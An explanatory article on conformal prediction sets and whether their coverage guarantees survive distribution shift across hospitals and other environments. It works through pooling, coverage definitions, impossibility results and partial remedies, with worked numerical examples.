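# Prediction sets that remain valid across different environments: invariance, distribution shift and what the guarantees require

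## What is a prediction set, and when is its coverage guaranteed?

A prediction set is a set of candidate answers that should contain the true answer with a stated probability, often 90%. For example, a model that predicts how long a new patient will stay in hospital can output a single number, such as six days, or a prediction set, such as the range from 1.5 to 10.5 days. At the 90% level, such ranges should contain the true length of stay for nine patients in ten. When the outcome is a category, the set is a list, such as two possible diagnoses.

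Conformal prediction is the standard way to prove such a claim. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) traces the method to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s. The proof works for any model, but it requires the new patient to resemble the earlier patients whose records set the width of the range, and a patient from a different hospital may not. Understanding what can go wrong there, and what might repair it, requires knowing how the guarantee works within a single hospital.

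Some notation first. X stands for the inputs, meaning whatever the model has to go on (age, diagnosis, severity of illness), and Y for the outcome. C(x) is the prediction set for a patient with inputs x. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true outcome, and the goal is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate that the user accepts, 0.1 for a 90% target. Coverage alone is cheap, since a range from zero to infinity has all of it. The aim is to reach the target with sets small enough to be useful.

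### Split conformal prediction step by step

The method works through a score, a number s(x, y) that is larger when outcome y fits input x worse. For a model f that predicts length of stay, the obvious score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the procedure in its most common form, split conformal prediction:

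1. Fit the model on one part of the data, and fix the score function.
2. Take n labelled cases that played no part in the fitting. These are the calibration data. Compute the score of each.
3. Sort the n scores in increasing order and let q be the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input x, report every outcome y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

With the absolute error as score, step 4 gives the range from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

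Suppose a hospital holds out 19 patients, and the model's errors on them, sorted and in days, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 3.1, 3.7, 4.5 and 8.2. With α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The 18th smallest error is 4.5 days, so the prediction set for each new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus 4.5 days. If the model predicts 6 days, the set runs from 1.5 to 10.5 days.

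The n + 1 in step 3 matters when calibration data are scarce. With 20 held-out patients, using the 18th smallest error as q would cover 90% of those patients but only 18/21, or about 86%, of new ones. The formula gives the 19th smallest error, which covers 19/21, or about 90.5%, of new patients. With eight patients or fewer, the rank given by the formula exceeds the number of patients, so q is infinite by convention and the set contains every possible outcome. An informative set requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases, which is 9 for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

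### Why the guarantee holds

Call the calibration scores S₁, …, Sₙ, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new patient's true outcome. Sₙ₊₁ is unknown when the patient arrives, but the prediction set contains the true outcome exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q.

If no two scores are equal, which we assume for now, whether the set covers the truth depends only on the new score's rank among all n + 1 scores, counted from the smallest. If that rank is k or lower, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below the new score, so q, the k-th smallest calibration score, lies above it and the set covers the truth. At any higher rank, at least k calibration scores lie below the new score, including q, so the set misses the truth. In the example, the range fails only if the new patient's error would rank 19th or 20th among the 20 errors.

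So how likely is a rank of k or lower? Random variables are exchangeable if they have the same joint distribution in any order. If the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, the new one has no special place among them: it is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n + 1. The probability of a rank of at most k is then

k / (n + 1) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

which is the guarantee. For 19 calibration patients it comes to 18/20, exactly 90%. Ties can only push coverage up. Without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), so the method does not buy its guarantee with sets that are far too cautious.

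The proof uses exchangeability only to claim that all ranks are equally likely. This assumption is weaker than the usual one of independent draws from a single distribution. If a hospital picks 20 patients at random from a list of 500, without picking anyone twice, the picks depend slightly on one another, but every order is equally likely, so the proof still applies. It does not apply if 19 patients come from one hospital and the 20th comes from another where stays are harder to predict, because the 20th error then tends to rank high.

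*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) states as a lemma that exchangeable patients give exchangeable scores. This holds only if the calibration patients had no more influence on the score function than the new patient had, which is why their data are held out from training. A model usually fits its training cases more closely than new ones, so a threshold taken from its training errors would be too low.

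The procedure can also be read as a hypothesis test, which is useful when there are several hospitals. For each candidate outcome y, we suppose that y is the new patient's true outcome and test whether the n + 1 cases look exchangeable. To get a p-value, we count the calibration scores that are at least as large as s(x, y), add one, and divide by n + 1. We keep y in the set if its p-value exceeds α. In the example, only one calibration error (8.2) is larger than five days, so a candidate five days from the prediction has a p-value of 2/20 = 0.10, which is too low to stay in the set. A candidate 4.5 days away has a p-value of 3/20 and stays. Tibshirani and colleagues argue that the hypothesis being tested is properly that the whole sample is exchangeable, rather than only that the new outcome equals y. A change of hospital can make this hypothesis false even at the true y, so the test can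 reject the true outcome for reasons unrelated to its value.

### A bad model costs width, not coverage

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. If the length-of-stay model predicted zero days for everyone, the errors would be the stays themselves, and q would be the 18th shortest of the 19 stays. The range from zero to q would be wide and the same for every patient, but it would still cover a new patient's stay with 90% probability.

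The choice of score determines what the sets look like, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call it the most important decision in practice. Absolute error gives every patient a range of the same width. Dividing that error by an estimate of how noisy the outcome is for similar patients gives wider ranges where prediction is harder. A third option uses a model that already predicts a lower and an upper limit, and scores each outcome by its signed distance from that interval, negative inside and positive outside. Calibration then widens or narrows every interval by the same amount at each end. *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty* applies this third score to blood pressure readings from a wearable sensor. For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability the model assigns to a label. If the threshold is 0.8, the set then contains every diagnosis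 to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%.

Tibshirani and colleagues prove that, for any joint distribution of X and Y, a conformal method whose score is the inverse of the conditional density of Y given X gives the smallest sets on average among all methods valid for exchangeable data. That density is unknown in practice, so getting small valid sets from conformal prediction still requires ordinary modelling work to estimate it well.

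### What the 90% is an average over

The guarantee so far is of marginal coverage, which means its probability is taken over everything random in the problem, including both the calibration patients and the new one. This makes it weaker than it sounds in two ways.

A hospital draws its calibration sample once and then uses the same threshold for months, so it wants to know the coverage given that sample, which is the share of future patients the threshold will cover. If the sample happens to contain unusually easy patients, the threshold will be too low for all future patients. For independent draws from one distribution, with no ties and (1 − α)(n + 1) a whole number, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this share follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). For the 19 patients above, this is Beta(18, 2), which has the intended mean of 0.9 but a standard deviation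 of about 6.5 percentage points. The hospital has a 42% chance of long-run coverage below 90% and an 8% chance of coverage below 80%. With 999 calibration patients, the standard deviation drops to less than one percentage point.

A more cautious user can ask for at least 90% coverage with high probability over the calibration draw, which requires a higher threshold. Even setting the threshold at the largest of 19 errors achieves 90% coverage in only about 86% of calibration draws. For 95% confidence, the hospital needs at least 29 calibration patients, and with exactly 29 it has to use the largest error. This guarantee requires independent draws rather than just exchangeable ones, because the empirical quantiles of exchangeable scores need not converge to the true quantiles, however many scores there are.

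Coverage given the input requires 90% coverage among patients with the same inputs x, for every x. Marginal coverage can hide large gaps in it. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (2026) reports an example with real length-of-stay data. Its ordinary conformal intervals covered 95.0% of patients against a target of 95%. But in the hardest of five patient groups, a modified method that adapts the interval width fell 4.1 points short, and this shortfall was 69% smaller than that of the ordinary intervals. The ordinary intervals must therefore have fallen about 13 points short in that group, covering roughly 82% of patients. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) reports the same pattern in Swiss intensive care units, with a separate model fitted to each unit. One of the conformal methods it compared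 covered too often when the predicted stay was short and too rarely when it was long.

No method can guarantee coverage at every value of a continuous input, for all distributions, and still produce informative sets. A coarser guarantee is easy to get by dividing patients into groups in advance, for example by age band, and computing a separate threshold within each group. Each group then has its own guarantee but needs its own calibration cases.

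### Environments, and how they differ

An environment is a source or setting, such as a hospital, a sensor or a region, with its own joint distribution of X and Y. The test environment is the one that new cases come from. Environments can matter a great deal. In the 2026 length-of-stay data, differences between hospitals accounted for 12.5% of the variance and differences between regions for another 40.8%, leaving less than half to differences between patients.

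A joint distribution splits into the distribution of X and the distribution of Y given X, and either part can change. Under covariate shift, only the distribution of X changes. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) gives the example of hospitals with different patient demographics. One has more elderly patients, but a patient of a given age and condition can expect the same outcome in both. Coverage can still fall, because it can be uneven across inputs. Suppose a threshold covers 95% of younger patients and 80% of older ones. Overall coverage is then 90% in a hospital where two thirds of patients are younger, but 85% where two thirds are older. If coverage held at the target level for every input, it would hold under any covariate shift.

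One can also split the joint distribution into the distribution of Y and that of X given Y. Under label shift, the distribution of Y changes but that of X given Y does not. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends this assumption when the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. For example, the flu causes the same symptoms in January and July, but more people have it in January. Label shift usually changes the distribution of Y given X as well. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. A patient with the symptom has a 47% probability of having the disease if one person in ten has it, but 7% if one in a hundred does.

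Conditional shift is any change in the distribution of Y given X. Common causes are differences in discharge and treatment policies, because two hospitals can treat identical patients differently, and changes in what the labels mean. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes patchy patterns in chest X-rays that doctors might once have labelled bacterial pneumonia and, after 2020, COVID-19 pneumonia. Unlabelled images from the new period would not reveal this shift, because only the correct label has changed.

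Terms for distribution shift vary between sources. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses "conditional shift" for a change in X given Y and "concept shift" for a change in the link from inputs to outcomes. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* uses "label shift" for a change in Y given X.

Even a simple conditional shift can greatly reduce coverage. Zou and Liu (2024), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data*, simulated a source and a target environment with the same inputs and the same linear relationship between X and Y, but different amounts of noise around the line. Over 1,000 runs, split conformal prediction using source data fell below its intended coverage in the target environment. If a model has learned the line exactly and the noise is normal, doubling the noise's standard deviation reduces the coverage of a 90% prediction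 interval to about 59%. If the noise shrinks instead, the interval covers more than 90% and is wider than necessary.

The loss of coverage can be smaller than that in real hospitals. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* targeted 90% coverage and found an error rate of 10.5% on patients from the same hospital system and 11.8% on an external database from many centres. The coverage proof applies only to the patients from the same hospital system.

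## What goes wrong when data from several environments are pooled?

A researcher with calibration data from several hospitals can pool all the cases and run split conformal prediction as usual. The guarantee then holds only for the mixture of environments that the pool represents, as Yang and Jin (2026) point out in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*.

To see why, suppose that environment k supplies a share πₖ of the pool. Let Fₖ(q) be the proportion of its cases with a score of q or less, which is the coverage that the threshold q gives there. With plenty of data from m environments, the pooled threshold is the q that solves

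π₁F₁(q) + … + πₘFₘ(q) = 1 − α.

This equation fixes only the weighted average of the coverages. At a 90% target, a new case has a 90% chance of being covered if it comes from the same environments in the same proportions. For a case from one particular environment, the chance can be much lower.

### Three environments and one threshold

Suppose a model's errors in three equally large environments are normal with mean zero and standard deviations 1, 1 and 3. The score is the absolute error and the target coverage is 90%. Separate calibration would give a threshold of about 1.64 in each of the two quiet environments and about 4.93 in the noisy one. The pooled threshold is about 3.13. It covers 99.8% of cases in each quiet environment and 70% in the noisy one, which averages to 90%. The intervals are almost twice as wide as they need to be in the quiet environments and about a third too narrow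 in the noisy one. More data would not help, because the pooled threshold converges to 3.13.

The 70% is almost the lowest coverage possible here. A 90% target allows one miss in ten across the pool, so if every miss falls in an environment with a third of the cases, its miss rate is three in ten. In general, an environment with share πₖ of the pool can have a miss rate of up to α/πₖ. At that target, this bound gives no protection to an environment that supplies a tenth of the pool or less. If the noisy environment supplied only 5% of the cases, the pooled threshold would drop to about 1.77 and cover 45% of that environment's cases.

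Coverage also changes if the mix of environments changes after calibration. If the noisy environment supplies 60% of new cases instead of a third, the threshold of 3.13 covers 82% of cases overall. In a new environment where the errors have a standard deviation of 5, it covers about 47%.

Pooling can produce prediction sets that cover too little even when the new environment is a random draw from the same population as the old ones. Suppose each environment has a one-in-three chance of being noisy, independently of the others. About 30% of the time, all three calibration environments will be quiet, and the resulting threshold of 1.64 will cover an average of only 74% of cases in the next environment. Averaged over all possible draws of the three environments, coverage is about 87%, however many cases each one supplies. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalized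 Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* that cases from the same group tend to resemble one another more than cases from different groups, so individual cases are not exchangeable. Ten thousand patients from three hospitals still provide only three examples of how hospitals differ. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) warns that a method that pools the distributions estimated within each group may also cover too little when the groups are few or unequal in size.

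### Does this happen with real data?

A pooled threshold can miss its target even at hospitals that supplied data for setting it. In *When Average Calibration Fails*, Shahid (2026) studied a model that marks tumour tissue in brain scans. The data came from a collection of 1,251 patients, and the analysis covered the 20 institutions with at least six patients each. The target was for the marked region to miss at most 10% of the tumour on average. Shahid used half of each institution's scans to set a single pooled threshold and the other half to test it. Averaged over three random splits, the miss rate exceeded the target at 8 of the 20 institutions and reached 17.8% at the worst. Some of the 8 may have exceeded it by chance, since the smallest institutions had only a few test scans. But chance is unlikely to explain the 15.0% miss rate at an institution with 382 patients, 30% of the total.

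Setting a separate threshold for each institution reduced the average number of institutions over the target to 1.3, but the marked regions averaged 83 times the size of the tumour, because small institutions had too few scans to set a useful threshold. Averaging the institutions' own thresholds with equal weight left 1.7 institutions over the target, with regions 2.3 times the size of the tumour. Weighting the average by number of patients instead left 8.3 over the target, about as many as pooling did. The weights therefore largely determined which institutions met the target.

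Pooled test results can hide such failures. In the three-environment example, the gaps between actual and target coverage are +9.8, +9.8 and −19.7 percentage points. They average almost zero, although their average size is 13 points. You, Ou and colleagues (2026) found this cancellation when predicting deaths among intensive care patients at 82 US hospitals, in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*. They compared a pooled threshold with separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement on record. With a logistic regression model and pooled test patients, separate thresholds brought coverage in the worse of the two groups 2.1 points closer to the target. When they evaluated each hospital separately and then averaged the results, the gain was only 0.7 points. Most of the difference arose because overcoverage at some hospitals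 had cancelled undercoverage at others in the pooled results.

Other studies test on an environment left out of calibration. Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026), in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, predicted deaths from sepsis using gene activity in the blood. They used four cohorts with 936 patients in total, testing on each in turn after calibrating on the other three pooled together. With 7,660 genes as inputs, coverage averaged 56.4% against a target of 90%. When they condensed the genes into 50 scores for biological processes, it averaged 91.0%. Calibrating on the test cohort itself brought coverage close to 90% with either set of inputs, which suggests that the change of cohort caused the shortfall. The choice of inputs appears to matter a great deal, but the evidence is thin because one cohort had only 35 patients and neither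 logistic regression model ranked patients by risk much better than chance.

Yang and Jin saw a similar drop in a dataset for predicting wealth from satellite images. When they calibrated on only urban or only rural areas, coverage fell as low as about 60%, against an intended 90%. In Zou and Liu's simulation, where only the noise differs between source and target data, coverage fell below the intended level at all six levels they tried, from 70% to 95%.

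In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models for chronic kidney disease on data from a hospital in India and calibrated each on 60 patients. On 61 other patients from the same dataset, four of the five models met the 90% coverage target. On a second cohort, from Boston, coverage was between 21% and 25% for all five.

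This second cohort is a poor guide to how much coverage ordinarily drops when a model moves between hospitals. It has 97 patients and comes from a demonstration dataset meant for workshops and software development. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing for everyone, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. The disease was also rarer, affecting 23.7% of patients instead of 62.5%. The logistic regression model gave every Boston patient exactly one label and covered 23.7% of them, the same coverage as labelling everyone ill. Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test rather than a formal external validation. It does show that a conformal guarantee offers no protection when a model stops working altogether.

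### What can "valid in a new environment" mean?

A claim that prediction sets remain valid in a new environment can refer to at least five goals. In the formulas below, P₁, …, Pₘ are the distributions of the source environments, (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ) are n new cases from the test environment, and C is the prediction set built from the source data.

Hierarchical coverage treats the test environment as a random draw. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, define it for a single new case:

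P(Y₁ ∈ C(X₁)) ≥ 1 − α.

The formula looks like ordinary coverage, but the probability is also taken over the random draw of the environment. The usual assumption is that the environments are exchangeable with one another and that the cases within each environment are exchangeable. Coverage can be poor in some environments and still meet the goal if higher coverage in others makes up for it.

A hospital that will use the sets for thousands of patients may want a promise about those patients together. Duchi and colleagues therefore also define (α, δ)-coverage:

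P(at least a fraction 1 − α of the n new cases are covered) ≥ 1 − δ.

With α = δ = 0.1, at least nine environments in ten should have at least 90% of their cases covered, and the rest may have any coverage. This goal also requires environments to be drawn at random, but Duchi and colleagues define it without assuming anything about how cases within an environment relate to one another.

Uniform coverage involves no random draw of environments. Yang and Jin require the target to hold in each source separately:

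min over k = 1, …, m of Pₖ(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability also averages over the calibration data. The new case may come from any of the sources, and the user need not know which one. A source that supplied 1% of the data gets the same protection as one that supplied half.

A fourth goal extends this protection to environments that resemble the sources. The convex hull of the sources is the set of all distributions obtained by mixing them in some proportions. Zou and Liu aim for

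P_T(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α for every T with D_f(T‖Q) ≤ ρ for some Q in the convex hull.

Here T is the distribution of the test environment, and the user sets ρ, the largest distance allowed between T and the mixture Q. The distance is an f-divergence, D_f(T‖Q) = E_Q[f(dT/dQ)], where dT/dQ is the ratio of the two densities and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. It is zero when T and Q are the same.

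The most demanding of the five is coverage conditional on the environment. Duchi and colleagues let the prediction set depend on the environment's identity e and require

P(at least a fraction 1 − α of the n new cases are covered | E = e) ≥ 1 − δ for every possible environment e,

where E is the environment drawn. This is closest to what an individual hospital wants, because good results elsewhere cannot compensate for bad results there.

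### Which goals imply which?

The fourth goal implies uniform coverage, since each source belongs to the convex hull and has distance zero from itself. Uniform coverage in turn implies coverage under every mixture of the sources. Yang and Jin argue that if coverage is at least 1 − α in every source, then any weighted average of those coverages is also at least 1 − α. The converse also holds, because each source is itself a mixture, with all the weight on that source. But Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026) note in *Multi-source conformal prediction* that guarantees for every group extend only to mixtures of those groups, so coverage need not hold outside the convex hull.

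Coverage conditional on the environment implies (α, δ)-coverage, because a bound that holds for every environment also holds on average over them. Hierarchical coverage and (α, δ)-coverage do not imply each other at the same α, and Duchi and colleagues describe results for the two as "not completely comparable". If the cases within an environment are exchangeable, however, each implies a weaker form of the other. A set with (α, δ)-coverage has hierarchical coverage of at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), which is 81% when both are 0.1. In the other direction, if the average miss rate is at most 1%, then at most one environment in ten can have a miss rate above 10%, so hierarchical coverage of 99% is enough for (0.1, 0.1)-coverage, but 90% is not.

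To illustrate these differences with the running example, suppose that two thirds of all environments are quiet (standard deviation 1), one third are noisy (standard deviation 3), and each supplies very many cases. The table gives the coverage of four fixed thresholds. Its last column is for an environment with standard deviation 5, which is outside this population.

| Threshold | Quiet | Noisy | Average over the population | Standard deviation 5 |
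|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 91% | 43% | 75% | 27% |
| 3.13 | 99.8% | 70% | 90% | 47% |
| 4.94 | over 99.9% | 90% | 97% | 68% |
| 5.88 | over 99.9% | 95% | 98% | 76% |

The threshold of 1.70 satisfies (0.1, 1/3)-coverage because it covers at least 90% of cases in two thirds of environments. Its average coverage is 75%, so it fails hierarchical coverage at the 90% level. The pooled threshold of 3.13 gives hierarchical coverage of 90% in this population, but it fails both uniform coverage and (0.1, 0.1)-coverage because a third of environments fall below 90%.

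Uniform coverage requires a threshold of about 4.94. The intervals in quiet environments are then three times as wide as necessary, because the same threshold has to be used for every case when its environment is unknown. If every environment were either quiet or noisy in this way, 4.94 would also achieve hierarchical, (α, δ)- and conditional coverage. Uniform coverage does not imply any of these in general, because it concerns only the environments already observed. If environments with a standard deviation of 5 were common, the same threshold could satisfy uniform coverage for the observed environments and still fail on average over new ones.

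The threshold of 5.88 adds a margin for environments near the sources. Total variation, an f-divergence, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Since 5.88 covers at least 95% of cases in every source, it covers at least 90% in any environment within a total variation distance of 0.05 of some mixture of the sources. If the new environment is certain to lie within that distance, hierarchical coverage follows too. The environment with standard deviation 5 is much further away, about 0.24 from the noisy source, and its coverage is only 76%. It would need a threshold of about 8.22 for 90% coverage. Larger standard deviations would need higher thresholds, so if the noise has no upper limit, no finite threshold is enough for every environment.

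## Can any method guarantee coverage in an arbitrary new environment?

No method can guarantee coverage in an arbitrary new environment unless its prediction sets are too large to be useful. In the example with normal errors, no finite threshold guaranteed coverage once the noise level had no upper limit. Every method has the same problem if it has no labelled cases from the new environment and assumes nothing about how outcomes there relate to inputs.

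### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose ten hospitals have supplied records of how long their patients stayed. An eleventh wants prediction sets for its own patients but has recorded no outcomes yet.

1. In world A, patients at the eleventh hospital stay as long as similar patients elsewhere. In world B, stays there have nothing to do with the inputs, and every length between 0 and 1,000 days is equally likely.
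2. The records from the ten hospitals are the same in both worlds, and so are the inputs of the new patients.
3. A method's output depends only on these data, so it produces the same sets in both worlds. If it also uses random numbers, the sets have the same distribution.
4. In world B, a range of L days contains at most a fraction L/1,000 of the stays. Coverage of 90% there requires ranges that average at least 900 days.
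5. The ranges therefore average at least 900 days in world A too, where ten days might have been enough.

The choice of 1,000 days was arbitrary, and a larger number would make the ranges even longer. A method that is valid in all such worlds therefore has ranges of infinite average length.

The argument for categories is similar. For each of ten possible diagnoses, there is a possible world in which every patient at the new hospital has that diagnosis. A method valid in all ten worlds must include each diagnosis with at least 90% probability, so its sets contain at least nine diagnoses on average.

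Dismissing world B as absurd, as any doctor would, assumes something about the new hospital. Every method that gives useful prediction sets in an unseen environment excludes worlds like B, and the methods differ mainly in how they do it.

### Coverage given the input

Statisticians first proved results of this kind for a single environment, where the goal was coverage of at least 1 − α (say, 90%) at every value of the input x, whatever the joint distribution of X and Y. Suppose a method achieves this and the outcome is a number. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that for every distribution, and for almost every x that has zero probability of occurring exactly, the prediction set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. If the outcome is instead one of K labels, each label is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, so the set contains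 at least (1 − α)K labels on average. Vovk's result is a version of a lemma by Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*.

The two-worlds argument explains why. If an input is continuous, the calibration data almost surely contain no case with the new patient's x. The two worlds can then differ only in the outcomes at that value. Tibshirani and colleagues turn this into a short proof by treating a prediction set as a hypothesis test. The calibration data have the same distribution in both worlds, so a test with error rate α in one world rejects with probability at most α in the other. When the range of outcomes is finite, the resulting sets are on average no smaller than those of a method that ignores the data and reports the full range with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise.

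The sets have to be this large even if the true distribution is well behaved, because the guarantee must hold for all distributions and the calibration data cannot rule out the badly behaved ones.

The result does not apply in two situations. One is when a particular x has positive probability. A method can then calibrate on cases with exactly that x, and with enough such cases its prediction sets can be small. The other is when we assume a model. For example, the textbook prediction interval for linear regression has exact coverage at every x if the relationship is linear and the noise is normal with constant variance.

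*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a weaker goal, which requires the target coverage within every group that makes up at least a share g of the population, however oddly the group is defined. A simple solution is to aim for marginal coverage of 1 − αg, because a group's miss rate is at most the overall miss rate divided by the group's share. The same calculation limited the miss rate of a pooled environment to α/πₖ.

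To guarantee 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, the overall target rises to 99%, which makes intervals 57% wider if the errors are normal. For groups as small as 1%, the target is 99.9%, the intervals are twice as wide as at 90%, and split conformal prediction needs at least 999 calibration cases to give a finite threshold. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can produce substantially shorter intervals on average. Narrower intervals are possible if the user restricts the groups in advance, for instance to patients within some distance of a given patient. The added width then depends on how complex the collection of groups is.

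### Coverage given the environment

Duchi and colleagues extend the impossibility result to coverage conditional on the environment by treating the environment's identity as one more input. A new hospital is then an input value that does not appear in the calibration data. As before, δ is the accepted probability that too few of an environment's cases are covered.

Vovk's result concerns inputs with zero probability. Hospitals are discrete, so Duchi and colleagues replace this condition with a weaker one. A distribution over environments is (ε, r)-indiscrete if every collection of environments with total probability at least r contains a smaller collection whose probability is above zero but at most ε. Roughly, every sizeable collection includes some rare environments. If no single environment has positive probability, the distribution meets the condition for all positive ε and r, provided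 there is a suitable notion of distance between environments.

They first prove a version for inputs, which extends Vovk's result to discrete ones. Their version for environments assumes m source environments drawn independently from an (ε/m, r)-indiscrete distribution. Suppose a method achieves coverage conditional on the environment without assumptions about the data distributions. Any collection of environments with total probability at least r then contains one where the prediction set has infinite length with probability at least

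1 − δ − 2√ε.

If no single environment has positive probability, the set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − δ in almost every environment.

The proof builds a world B by taking a collection of environments with total probability at most ε/m and making the outcome there uniform between −κ and κ, regardless of the inputs. The m source environments probably include none of these, so the data have almost the same distribution as before. The 2√ε in the bound allows for the small chance that one is included. If the method gave finite sets in the changed environments, those sets would miss almost every outcome for large enough κ, which contradicts the guarantee.

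Suppose there are N equally likely hospitals and data from m = 10 draws, with δ = 0.1. Each hospital has probability 1/N, so ε is 10/N. The set for any given hospital then has infinite length at least 80% of the time if there are 4,000 hospitals, and at least 70% of the time if there are 1,000. With fewer than 50, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. This makes sense because when there are only a few hospitals, any one of them may well appear in the calibration data, where it can have its own threshold.

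The theorem also requires the prediction sets within one environment to have the same length for every input, as with a prediction plus or minus a fixed number of days. Duchi and colleagues make this restriction to simplify the statement and the proof. Without it, a method could report every possible outcome for slightly more than 90% of patients and an empty set for the rest. With many patients, this method would usually meet the coverage requirement, even though the empty sets have finite length. Its sets would be no more useful, so dropping the restriction does not seem to offer an easy way to get useful predictions.

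### Coverage for chosen groups of environments

A more modest goal is possible. Let f be a function that gives each environment a weight of zero or more, and call an environment E "covered" if more than a fraction 1 − α of its cases are in their prediction sets. Coverage conditional on the environment essentially requires

E[f(E) · 1{E is covered}] ≥ (1 − δ) · E[f(E)]

for every such f, including one that puts all its weight on a few rare hospitals. The impossibility result depends on those extreme weights. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, developed a relaxation for single environments that requires the inequality only for functions in a class G chosen in advance. Duchi and colleagues apply it to whole environments:

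1. Start with a family of prediction sets that grow with a threshold and do not depend on the calibration data, such as a fixed model's prediction plus or minus τ.
2. For each source environment, find the smallest τ that covers more than a fraction 1 − α of its cases. Call it Sᵢ.
3. Use quantile regression to fit a function g from the class G, so that about a fraction 1 − δ of the Sᵢ lie below g(Eᵢ). The fit also includes the new environment, with a trial value s in place of its unknown S.
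4. Find the largest s that is still compatible with the fit, and use it as the threshold in the new environment. A binary search is enough, because the quantity that decides compatibility never falls as s rises.

The inequality then holds for every nonnegative f in G, less a correction if the user adds a penalty to keep g simple.

The guarantee depends on G. If G contains only constant functions, the result is ordinary (α, δ)-coverage. If it contains indicators for rural and urban hospitals, then with α = δ = 0.1, at least 90% of rural hospitals have at least 90% of their patients covered, and the same is true of urban hospitals. If it contains the number of beds, the guarantee also holds when hospitals are weighted by that number, which is equivalent to drawing the next hospital with probability proportional to that number.

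More detailed guarantees need more source environments. With separate groups and no penalty, the method amounts to computing a conformal threshold separately in each group, and at δ = 0.1 each group needs at least nine source hospitals for its threshold to be finite. The environments must still be exchangeable, so the guarantee applies to a rural hospital drawn from the same population as the rural hospitals in the data, but not to a new kind of hospital.

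### What unlabelled cases can reveal

A new hospital often has many patient records before it has outcomes. The records can be used to estimate how the distribution of X has changed, and if nothing else has changed, reweighting the calibration data can restore coverage. But they cannot reveal whether the distribution of Y given X has also changed. In the two-worlds argument, the new patients' inputs were the same in both worlds, so collecting more inputs would not help determine which world the hospital is in.

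Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, work out the cost for class-wise coverage, which requires

P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = c) ≥ 1 − α for every class c.

To illustrate the construction, suppose a new hospital needs to classify tissue images, 20% of which have an unfamiliar stain. For these images, the label "tumour" scores above the threshold that would be right for tumours in the familiar images. None of the unfamiliar images show tumours in the first world, and all of them do in the second. In both worlds, 5% of all the images are familiar ones that show tumours.

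In the second world, 80% of tumours are in unfamiliar images. To cover 90% of all tumours, the method must therefore include the label "tumour" for at least 87.5% of those images, even if it covers every tumour in the familiar ones. Without outcome labels, it must do the same in the first world, where these added labels are all wrong and increase the average set size by 0.175.

Unlabelled data are more useful when the user can bound the shift. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) assumes that class proportions stay the same and that the inputs of each class move by no more than a fixed distance. Its basic method calibrates on the new inputs, using the classifier's predictions as if they were true labels. The paper proves that coverage is at least 1 − α minus two penalties, one for the classifier's loss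 on source data and one proportional to the average size of the shift. The guaranteed coverage is therefore below 1 − α whenever the classifier is imperfect.

In practice, the basic method's coverage was too low because its sets contained at most one label. An improved version assigns random labels to inputs where the classifier is uncertain, which raises the threshold. Siahkali and colleagues tested this version on images altered by noise and changes in appearance, with a target coverage of 80%. The table compares it with calibration on source labels and on true labels from the altered images.

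| Images | Source labels | No target labels, improved method | True target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), strong shift | 24% coverage, 0.4 labels | 53%, 2.3 labels | 80%, 5.5 labels |
| 100 object types (CIFAR-100), mild shift | 75%, 4.5 labels | 93%, 15.2 labels | 80%, 5.8 labels |

The improved method helped in both cases, but its coverage was still 27 points too low in one and 13 points too high in the other, where its prediction sets were more than twice as large as necessary. A user without target labels could not have measured either error.

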